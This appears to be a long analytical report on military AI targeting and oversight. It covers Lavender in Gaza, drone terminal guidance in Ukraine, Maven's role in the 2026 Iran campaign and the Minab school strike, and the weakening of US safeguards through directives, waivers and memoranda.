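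### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, used accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers to describe Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used to find suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and officers treated people above a threshold as possible targets. According to the figures Kane and Chaudhry cite, it flagged some 37,000 people. Officers put its error rate at about 10%, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds deciding whether to approve each target.

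At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 wrong names, though not as many wrong strikes, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list. The officers told +972 that they mostly used the 20 seconds to check that the target was a man. That check might reveal that a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not to his brother.

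According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after checking several hundred names by hand and finding about 90% of them correct. Reviewers couldn't tell from that average which names were wrong. The army used the result to justify lighter review, although a one-in-ten error rate in decisions to kill arguably called for more scrutiny.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required an analyst to examine each target independently. The officers' account is compatible with such a rule, because the people applying it could have spent only 20 seconds on each examination. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software classified people, and only the army's records could settle that. The six officers' matching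 descriptions are good evidence that the routine existed where they worked, but not of how closely other units followed it.

### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches the video over one radio link and steers over another, and a jammer overwhelms both links with noise. The links tend to fail in the last few hundred meters before the target, because vehicles often carry their own jammers and a diving drone can lose its line of sight to the pilot.

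Terminal guidance gets around this problem in four steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and finds a target.
2. The pilot marks the target on the screen.
3. A chip on the drone compares each video frame with the one before and steers to keep the marked object in the center.
4. The drone completes the attack whether or not the link survives.

A person still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack in the final seconds if a truck turns out to be an ambulance or a soldier raises his hands. Accepting this risk gives militaries a large advantage. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need between one and two drones per hit instead of about seven.

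By 2025, both Russia and Ukraine had drones that could guide themselves to a target after an operator had chosen it. Several Ukrainian companies were selling terminal guidance modules, and that summer the Pentagon ordered 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine from Auterion, a drone software company. Russia had fitted target-tracking software to its Lancet attack drones. Ukrainian military intelligence also described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. That description came from Russia's enemy after it had examined wreckage, which can show which computer a drone carried but not how often its operators let the computer choose targets.

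By late 2026, the two armies had at least what these reports describe. There is no reliable public count of how many attacks drones now finish alone. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone makers maintained in March 2026 that a person makes the final decision to strike. That is probably true of drones with terminal guidance if the final decision is when the pilot marks the target, though manufacturers also have an interest in saying so.

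*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses the war in Ukraine as an example of how competition can override efforts to govern weapons, since both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks. But using more drones does not necessarily mean giving up human control. In 2024, Russia responded to jamming with drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, and Ukraine soon did the same. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range, but it shows that an army under heavy pressure can sometimes protect the pilot's link to the drone instead of removing the pilot.

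### The pace of the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon counted 13,000 strikes in the campaign over 38 days.

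Other sources give different counts. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets, and one target can take several strikes. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, counts 13,500 strikes and writes that Maven supported almost all of them. If the White House figure is right, the campaign hit an average of about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's pace. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, so the pace fell from about 460 a day in the first 12 days to fewer than 300 a day afterwards.

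Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's work to a Palantir conference in March. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It matched targets with nearby forces and proposed how to carry out each attack, including which munitions to use.

Claude's role is less clear. The Decoder reports that the model suggested the 1,000 targets, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference matters a lot for human review, because an officer can simply approve a ranked list of targets but still has to work out what a point of interest is. Defense One (2026) also cautions that Claude was one component of the system. Anthropic was in a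 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use.

The last public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Livingstone reports that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. The models have changed since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how Maven performed in Iran. They also measure whether the software recognizes an object in an image, not whether the object is a lawful target. Kane and Chaudhry's more serious complaint is that nobody, inside or outside the program, can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct.

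There is also no good evidence that earlier versions protected civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the United States introduced the technology, but other parts of the campaign could have changed at the same time.

### The arithmetic of review

American targeting doctrine requires officers to positively identify a target, estimate civilian harm and obtain a legal review before a commander approves a strike. If this takes one reviewer 20 minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The project has since reported a pace of 5,000 targets in a day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

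| Targets per day | Time per target with 42 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 340, the campaign average | 59 minutes | 15 |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000 | 4 minutes | 209 |
| 24,000, or 1,000 an hour all day | 50 seconds | 1,000 |

The staffing numbers are illustrative, because Central Command has not published how many people reviewed targets or how long they took. The 20-minute review time is an assumption. A tank in open desert would need less time, and a building in a town would need far more. The calculation also leaves out breaks, second opinions and time spent waiting for a new satellite image.

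Even so, the table shows that an army can fight a fast campaign without rushing its reviews. An army with enough reviewers for the first day's targets would have had nearly an hour per target at the average pace. It could also have reviewed fixed sites, such as bases and headquarters, before the war began. Review becomes hasty when software multiplies the proposed targets and the army doesn't add reviewers.

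Adding reviewers would help only if they could check the software's work, including the options it had ruled out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, on the assumption that human judgment is preserved when a person approves the strike. They want the directive to require careful review of each AI-generated target at every stage, with one named person accountable for each engagement. At 5,000 targets a day, that would require several hundred more staff or a much slower campaign.

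### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. Iranian officials first announced higher totals, and a local prosecutor later put the toll at 156. AFP reported in *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026) that it could not reach the site to check.

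The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. A fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images later showed new public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data, still labeled the building as military. Officers at Central Command set the coordinates from that label, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times. Just Security adds that the officers reportedly did not check the data against current images. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and written a note, but the people who chose the target never saw it.

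Most early evidence suggested that AI did not cause the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that a human check might not have helped, because reviewers with the old information had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. In August, Kane and Chaudhry concluded that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error.

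A similar mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of an arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the CIA's staff was spread thin.

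Later reporting gave AI a larger role in the strike. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

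These accounts are consistent with one another. On the evidence so far, the false label came from a database that people had failed to update, not from an AI model misclassifying an image of the school as a barracks. The software passed the label along. Some staff apparently believed the software was checking how old the data was, which its maker says was never its responsibility. At Minab the warning was in a separate system and everyone could assume that someone else was responsible for the check, whereas the inspectors who found the *Thresher*'s bad pipe joints at least recorded them for the people in charge of the submarine.

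Requiring a person to approve each strike does not fix this, since the approver would have seen the same label. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Requiring a recent image before any target could go forward would have addressed the failure, whether or not AI had proposed the target.

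### Pressure from the enemy and other causes

In Ukraine, enemy jamming is clearly the main reason for taking control from the pilot. Russian and Ukrainian jammers cut the link between pilot and drone, and a drone that needs the link misses its target. When a cable offered another way to keep the link, both armies used it, which suggests that they gave up the pilot's control because of jamming, not because they had stopped valuing it.

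Pressure from the enemy explains less of what happened in Gaza. The Hamas attack that began the war killed about 1,200 people in Israel and gave commanders urgent reasons to strike back, but Hamas had no targeting software for Israel to outpace. The officers who spoke to +972 described pressure from their own superiors, who kept demanding more targets after the army had used up those it had prepared. They also said the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel had loosened its rules on civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack. The military acknowledged a change and said it had followed the law.

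Looser rules of this kind make a strike more deadly even if the reviewer has identified the right person, so they are a separate problem from weak review. They also make weak review more harmful, because a strike on a wrongly identified person can then kill a family or a building full of neighbors. The demand for targets affects review more directly. At 20 minutes each, 42 reviewers could have examined all 37,000 names in about 37 days. Militants move, so the decision about when and where to strike may have to be quick, but an analyst can usually take longer to decide whether someone belongs to Hamas.

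The case that enemy pressure was to blame is even weaker at Minab. The United States chose the day the war began, and the school had stood in the same place for about a decade, so officers could have checked it in any of the preceding months. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had focused on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. This suggests that the record became outdated through neglect.

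Staff cuts had also removed people whose job was to find such mistakes. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on nearby civilians. The Pentagon set up a formal program for this in 2022, with about 200 people. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one before the war. Wes Bryant, who lost his job in the program, said it now existed mostly on paper. Bryant has a personal stake, but the Pentagon could easily disprove the cut from ten to one if it were false.

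Competition may have contributed earlier by persuading the Pentagon to value speed over these checks, but we can't tell that from the strike itself. Lawfare argues that AI makes such neglect more dangerous because it lets an operator engage more targets, which can magnify old sources of error. If so, stale data that once caused one bad strike in a slow campaign could cause several in a fast one.

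| Safeguard | Who owned it? | Could the users waive it? | Did it cost speed? | If it lapsed, what restored it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Lavender's list | The Israeli military | Not formally, but they could approve in seconds | Yes, for every name | No publicly known change |
| The pilot's control of a drone until impact | The army that chose the drone | Yes, by using terminal guidance | Little time, but many missed targets under jamming | Fiber-optic cable, for some drones |
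| Check that target data are current | Intelligence agencies and Central Command | Not formally, but officers reportedly skipped it | Yes, though mostly before the war | An inquiry, still unpublished in late October 2026 |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | Pentagon leaders | Pentagon leaders could cut it | Some, mostly before a strike | A handful of posts returned during the war |

Palantir has also responded, though only in its marketing. By November 2026 it was stressing civilian protection as it faced a divided Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

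### What leaks, official claims and inquiries can establish

Leaks are the best source on daily practice. No official document would have revealed that reviewers spent 20 seconds on a name. But the people who leak choose what to disclose, and they may know only some of the facts. In the Minab case, officials who discussed the same investigation blamed human error in March and overreliance on AI in September. Investigators may have learned more in between. Or the March sources may have wanted to protect a program they valued, or the September sources to spread the blame.

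Official statements are better evidence when they go against the speaker's interest or commit a named person to a fact. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars describes this as the US military's first such public declaration about individual strikes. Moore's statement established that the military used the software in combat, but it didn't include an error rate. Totals such as 13,000 targets help to measure pace, but they come from a government that wanted to advertise that pace.

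Officials can also give answers that are accurate but uninformative. Admiral Bradley Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that his staff had examined 39 reported incidents and that only the one at Minab "correlated" with an American strike, but he did not say that the United States was responsible. Outside investigators can supply some of the missing information. Airwars named the dead, and weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which only the United States was known to be using in the war. Investigators can establish who died and who fired, but not what the reviewer saw on the screen.

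An official inquiry with access to the logs could trace the false label from the database to the missile and establish how long each officer looked at it. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that the formal investigation would interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. But the investigation would describe only one strike, chosen because it went wrong. To estimate how often review fails, investigators would also need a random sample of approved targets and a count of those that reviewers rejected.

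The government also decides when to release the findings. Investigators submitted theirs to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. AP (2026) found that the Pentagon had still not formally released the findings more than 120 days after the strike. In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) reported a plan to hold the report until after the midterm elections. After the Belgrade bombing, by contrast, the CIA director explained the error to Congress that same year.

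## Government orders on AI adoption in 2025 and 2026

US officials changed many of the rules for military AI in 2025 and 2026. Most of the public orders affect the safeguards around human review of weapons, by making requirements easier to waive or by rewarding offices for speed, but none abolishes the review itself. The officials behind these orders usually cite foreign rivals as the reason. New rules for civilian agencies in 2025 also kept human review but dropped some of the protections that went with it.

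### Approval of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced a directive from 2012. It classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input.

Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is looser than it may sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, adds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that its drafters deliberately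 left out the words "human in the loop".

One of Horowitz's examples is a missile for air combat in places where radios don't work. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then uses its own image-recognition software to search for a target and can't be called back. Horowitz considers this acceptable because accountable people made an informed decision before the launch. The directive requires the weapon to finish within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input. But a commander who decides beforehand can't take account of an airliner that enters the area afterwards.

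Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, in addition to the usual tests and legal checks:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They examine the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review.
2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research chief. The three officials look at the test results, the training and a full legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
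3. If later changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take the weapon well outside what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

This senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, non-lethal weapons for use against equipment, or supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles or drones.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in these approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. However, a waiver covers only the senior review, so the weapon must still be tested and designed to allow human judgment. The U.S. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report every waiver to the congressional defense committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

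It is hard to tell how much effect this safeguard has had. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had needed the senior review. When a reporter asked in 2023 which weapons had gone through it, the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The 2019 statement could mean that nobody was proposing such weapons, perhaps because many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed the directive banned them. It could also mean that developers designed their weapons to fit the exemptions.

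### What the directive leaves out

The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations, unarmed vehicles or anything else that isn't a weapon. It therefore doesn't cover the Maven Smart System or Agent Network. Rosen and Anderson-Samways complained that it leaves out decision-support systems in general. It also doesn't cover an agent that breaks into an enemy's computers, even if the agent shuts down a power station.

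Even for weapons, a brief human decision can be enough for a system to count as semi-autonomous under the directive. Software may find possible targets, rank them, suggest when to fire and guide the missile, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The definition doesn't require that the operator have the time or information to reject a target. If an officer approves a target from a machine's list after 20 seconds, the missile that hits it is still semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

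Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how a military intends to use it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could make such a weapon autonomous in practice by changing how crews use it, without modifying the weapon itself. The directive forbids this unless senior officials approve, but an outsider would find a breach difficult to detect.

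CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would close much of the gap, because an agent that narrows a commander's options would then fall under the same rules as the missile. A House committee's defense bill would similarly extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said this would be a "big change".

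### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the whole department. In it, the Department of War (2026) describes the adoption of military AI as a race and orders every part of the department to become "AI-first". It also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In AI research, "alignment" usually means that a system pursues what its users intend. Here it could also mean agreement among the department's many offices, since the sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates. Hegseth was telling the department either to field systems that may not do what their users want or not to wait for every office to agree. In either case, the strategy treats delay as generally worse than error and gives no evidence for this. That may be right for an agent that books travel and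 wrong for one that proposes targets, but the strategy doesn't distinguish between them.

Hegseth also wrote that the United States must build on its existing lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large lead lets a competitor be more careful unless losing would be terrible. An official who believes the country is ahead and still wants to accept more risk must therefore think the lead is small or the stakes are very high.

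The strategy lists obstacles for the department to remove. They include slow contracting, hiring and data sharing, but also testing, certification and "authorizations to operate", the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a government network. Under the strategy, officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war". The under secretary for research and engineering sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

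That under secretary also receives monthly progress reports on the strategy's main projects, and is one of the officials who must approve autonomous weapons before development. The same person is therefore responsible for both speed and part of the safety review. The Navy's SUBSAFE program separates these roles. The strategy doesn't require the board to set an end date for a waiver, publish the waiver or tell Congress about it. It also doesn't make clear whether the board could set aside Directive 3000.09. The directive isn't a law, but it says only the deputy secretary can grant waivers.

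The board has no power over requirements that Congress has put into law. For example, federal law requires realistic operational tests of major weapons programs before full production, though most AI software is not a major program. Legal requirements can still go unmet through neglect. The 2026 defense act requires a steering committee on AI, but LawAI, a research institute, argues that Congress may have to press the committee if it misses its reporting deadline.

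### Thirty days, and how the Pentagon measures success

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to arrange with its suppliers to make the latest models available to troops within 30 days of public release. The order makes the ability to do this a primary criterion for buying models. Strictly, it requires only that the department be able to provide models this quickly, so an official could still hold back a particular model, though doing so would go against the order's purpose.

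Thirty days can be enough for a useful test. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that a planning agent makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of its plans. That requires about 300 test plans with no serious errors. If an expert needs two hours to grade each plan, grading takes 600 hours, or just under four weeks for four experts. An office could repeat this for every new model if it had a ready set of test cases and enough graders. Otherwise, it would have to skip the test or run one too small to show much.

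Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after a change to a weapon, to make sure that its safety features still work. A model inside a weapon would therefore need retesting with every update. The directive does not require this for an agent that only plans attacks.

The strategy also changes what managers must show their superiors. The AI office must rank projects by speed and impact, and measure how quickly they are deployed and how much people use them. Future funding will depend mainly on measures of use and "mission impact". A manager who delays an agent for another month of tests immediately does worse on speed. If the tests find a serious flaw, the manager gets no obvious credit, because the strategy doesn't require anyone to count errors or bad recommendations that reviewers reject. The impact measures might capture some failures, but a wrong target that nobody investigates would look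 like a success.

Two of the seven main projects build AI agents. Agent Network covers "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Enterprise Agents is to produce a standard method for developing and deploying agents quickly and securely in the department's office work. Hegseth wanted users to demonstrate all seven projects within six months, by 9 July. Neither agent project is itself a weapon, so their main safeguards are the tests, security approvals and internal policies that the board can waive.

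The strategy does not repeal the requirement for human judgment, but its public text doesn't mention that requirement. The strategy requires AI contracts to permit any lawful use and orders the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new approach. That order could have a wide effect because it lets officials revise older safeguards one at a time, without a single public repeal.

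### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption. It claims that competitors have used military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but the public text includes no evidence for this.

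The memorandum keeps more explicit safeguards than the January strategy. It calls for testing and "validation and verification", but doesn't say that the testers must be independent. Commanders remain accountable for lawful use, and AI systems must be controllable. The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, a definition that a human on the loop would satisfy.

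The order of the changes matters as well:

- On 5 June, the memorandum rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of 2024 and its associated guidance.
- By 3 September, officials had to update Directive 3000.09, write a new policy for AI in national security systems and issue a classified annex.
- By 3 October, they had to speed up procurement and submit common methods for testing AI.

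The old guidance thus ended up to three months before its replacement was due. Among other things, it had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons. Other American commitments still include that limit, but no other commitment preserved the general rules for high-impact military and intelligence AI. The officials rewriting the weapons directive also had to finish a month before the common test methods were due.

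EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. EPIC, a privacy group, is most concerned with surveillance. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) focused more on military risks. He asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. He also warned that an enemy could trigger an accident with a hastily fielded system to persuade an ally to withdraw American access to its bases.

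The Pentagon must now review the directive every year, which according to CSIS is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Annual review could improve the safeguard, since the previous text went more than a decade without an update while the technology changed. But it also gives officials who want fewer checks a regular chance to remove them.

No revised directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is the latest public text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or withheld a new version. An existing law requires it to tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days, but the committees don't have to publish the notice.

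### A new command and new software procedures

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported that it is meant to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. A 30 November memorandum approved its mission to bring together the services' scattered drone programs and supply large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October.

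Creating such a command requires authorization from Congress. The November memorandum states that the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass legislation. Congress may well authorize one, because a Senate committee's draft bill already includes a similar command, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers the Army and Navy use to train people and buy equipment. Special Operations Command already has such powers, and Directive 3000.09 makes it responsible for testing its own autonomous weapons. If the new command gets the same status, the people responsible for fielding drones quickly will also run many of the tests. The services already do this, and outside testers would still examine major programs. But those testers would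 matter more, and the administration proposed cutting their office's budget by two-thirds.

Pentagon procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect in September. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Few testers rejected the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, so a procedure that relied mainly on programmers' approval would probably be weak.

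### The budget office's rules for civilian agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how civilian agencies use AI. Its memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 required minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI that affects rights or safety | "High-impact" AI, which is similar in scope |
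| Human oversight | Agencies had to identify actions that AI could not take without a person | Agencies must provide oversight suited to the use |
| People who lose a decision | Notice, human reconsideration and, where practicable, a way to opt out of AI | Human review and an appeal, where appropriate |
| Waivers | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing | The same |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
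| National security systems | Exempt | Exempt |

Suppose a welfare office uses an agent to draft refusals of disability benefit. Under the 2024 rules, the office would have had to decide in advance whether the agent could send a refusal without a clerk, and to tell claimants when AI contributed to a refusal. The 2025 rules still require tests, trained staff, monitoring and human oversight, but they give the office more freedom to decide what that oversight involves. A claimant who doesn't know that AI played a part may be less likely to ask for a human review.

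The later memorandum also exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum practices if the agency registers them and meets certain conditions. This is reasonable for a real experiment, but an agency could keep extending a pilot because the full requirements are inconvenient.

A chief AI officer can waive a requirement under either memorandum if following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must explain the decision in writing and report it to OMB within 30 days. These conditions are tighter than those for the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. But the officer who grants the waiver is also supposed to promote AI within the agency, so this safeguard too depends on someone with mixed incentives.

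The civilian rules have one important advantage over Directive 3000.09. Under M-25-21, AI can count as high-impact even when a person oversees the decision, so the welfare office must still test its agent if a clerk signs off on the results. The weapons directive exempts a weapon from senior review when a person selects the target. The civilian approach fits the experiments on automation bias better because it doesn't rely on a reviewer to catch problems that testing would have found.

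Neither OMB memorandum applies to AI in national security systems. In 2024 the Biden administration covered much of this gap with separate guidance, which Trump's NSPM-11 has rescinded. NSPM-11 calls for replacement rules as consistent as possible with M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". If the drafters follow M-25-21 closely, military planning agents could face firmer testing and oversight requirements than they do under Directive 3000.09, but the exemption will remain large if the drafters use the qualification freely.

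Put to the four questions, the American safeguards compare as follows:

| Safeguard | Who owned it? | Could the users waive it? | Did it cost speed? | If it lapsed, what restored it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Senior Pentagon officials | No, but the deputy secretary could | Yes, before development and fielding | Has not openly lapsed; an update is overdue |
| Pentagon tests and approvals not set by law | Testing, security and policy offices | Not alone, but the Barrier Removal Board could | Yes, mostly before use | Still in force where the board has not waived them |
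| The 2024 rules for national security AI | The White House and the agencies | Agency AI chiefs could, in writing | Yes, mostly before use | Rescinded in June 2026; a replacement was due in September |
| OMB's minimum practices | OMB and agency AI chiefs | Agency AI chiefs could, in writing | Yes, before use and in some decisions | A narrower version replaced them in 2025 |

### What China and Britain have written down

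According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials have said that they may be forced to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. Trump's claim that competitors disregard oversight adds to that pressure. China's public documents do not support the claim, though they are weak evidence of what its army does.

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 that names the officials who must approve a weapon or the tests it must pass. Its main statements are diplomatic papers, including a December 2021 position paper on military AI that called on countries to keep weapons under human control and ensure that people can stop them at any time. Horowitz's missile would not meet that standard because nobody can call it back after launch, although it would meet the American one.

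A Chinese paper for United Nations talks in 2022 was much less demanding. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed their five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to build, and would allow a drone that hunts soldiers by itself but has an off switch.

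China could therefore develop most autonomous weapons without contradicting its own position. So could the United States, because Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any category of weapon. The directive provides little evidence of how American officers review targets in practice, and Chinese diplomatic papers provide even less about China's army. Captured equipment, exercises or procurement records would provide better evidence.

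NSPM-11 orders the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including how other governments regulate it. This information could confirm beliefs about rivals or correct them, as better intelligence corrected the belief in a missile gap in 1961. But the administration ordered faster adoption without waiting for the findings.

Britain's policy has firmer wording than either. Its defense ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes AI weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, covers AI across the armed forces, including the planning software that the American directive leaves out. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, which could cause trouble when their officers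 share a targeting system.

Britain faces Russia as a rival and is trying to connect its sensors and weapons more quickly. Its policy shows that a government under this pressure can still keep a stricter written rule. However, "context-appropriate" is nearly as flexible as "appropriate", and the British rules have not been tested in a major war either.

### The case for speed

Slow adoption has drawbacks that a list of safeguards leaves out. A department that can update its software within 30 days can deliver fixes just as quickly, and a faster fix might have prevented the Patriot failure of 1991. Better software could also find some outdated records like the one behind the Minab strike, if someone set it up to look for them.

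Horowitz adds that American forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications, where a weapon that needs constant contact with its operator would be useless. Ukraine's experience with jamming supports this. Horowitz also argues that three myths about Directive 3000.09 are slowing the Pentagon down: that it bans autonomous weapons, requires a human in the loop, and restricts research and prototypes. Horowitz describes the directive's senior review as a simple checklist of things any weapon should be able to do.

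The 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the review supports Horowitz on this point, though he helped to write the policy and is likely to think it reasonable. The review cannot have directly delayed weapons that did not have to undergo it. It may have discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons at all, but explaining the rule better would address that.

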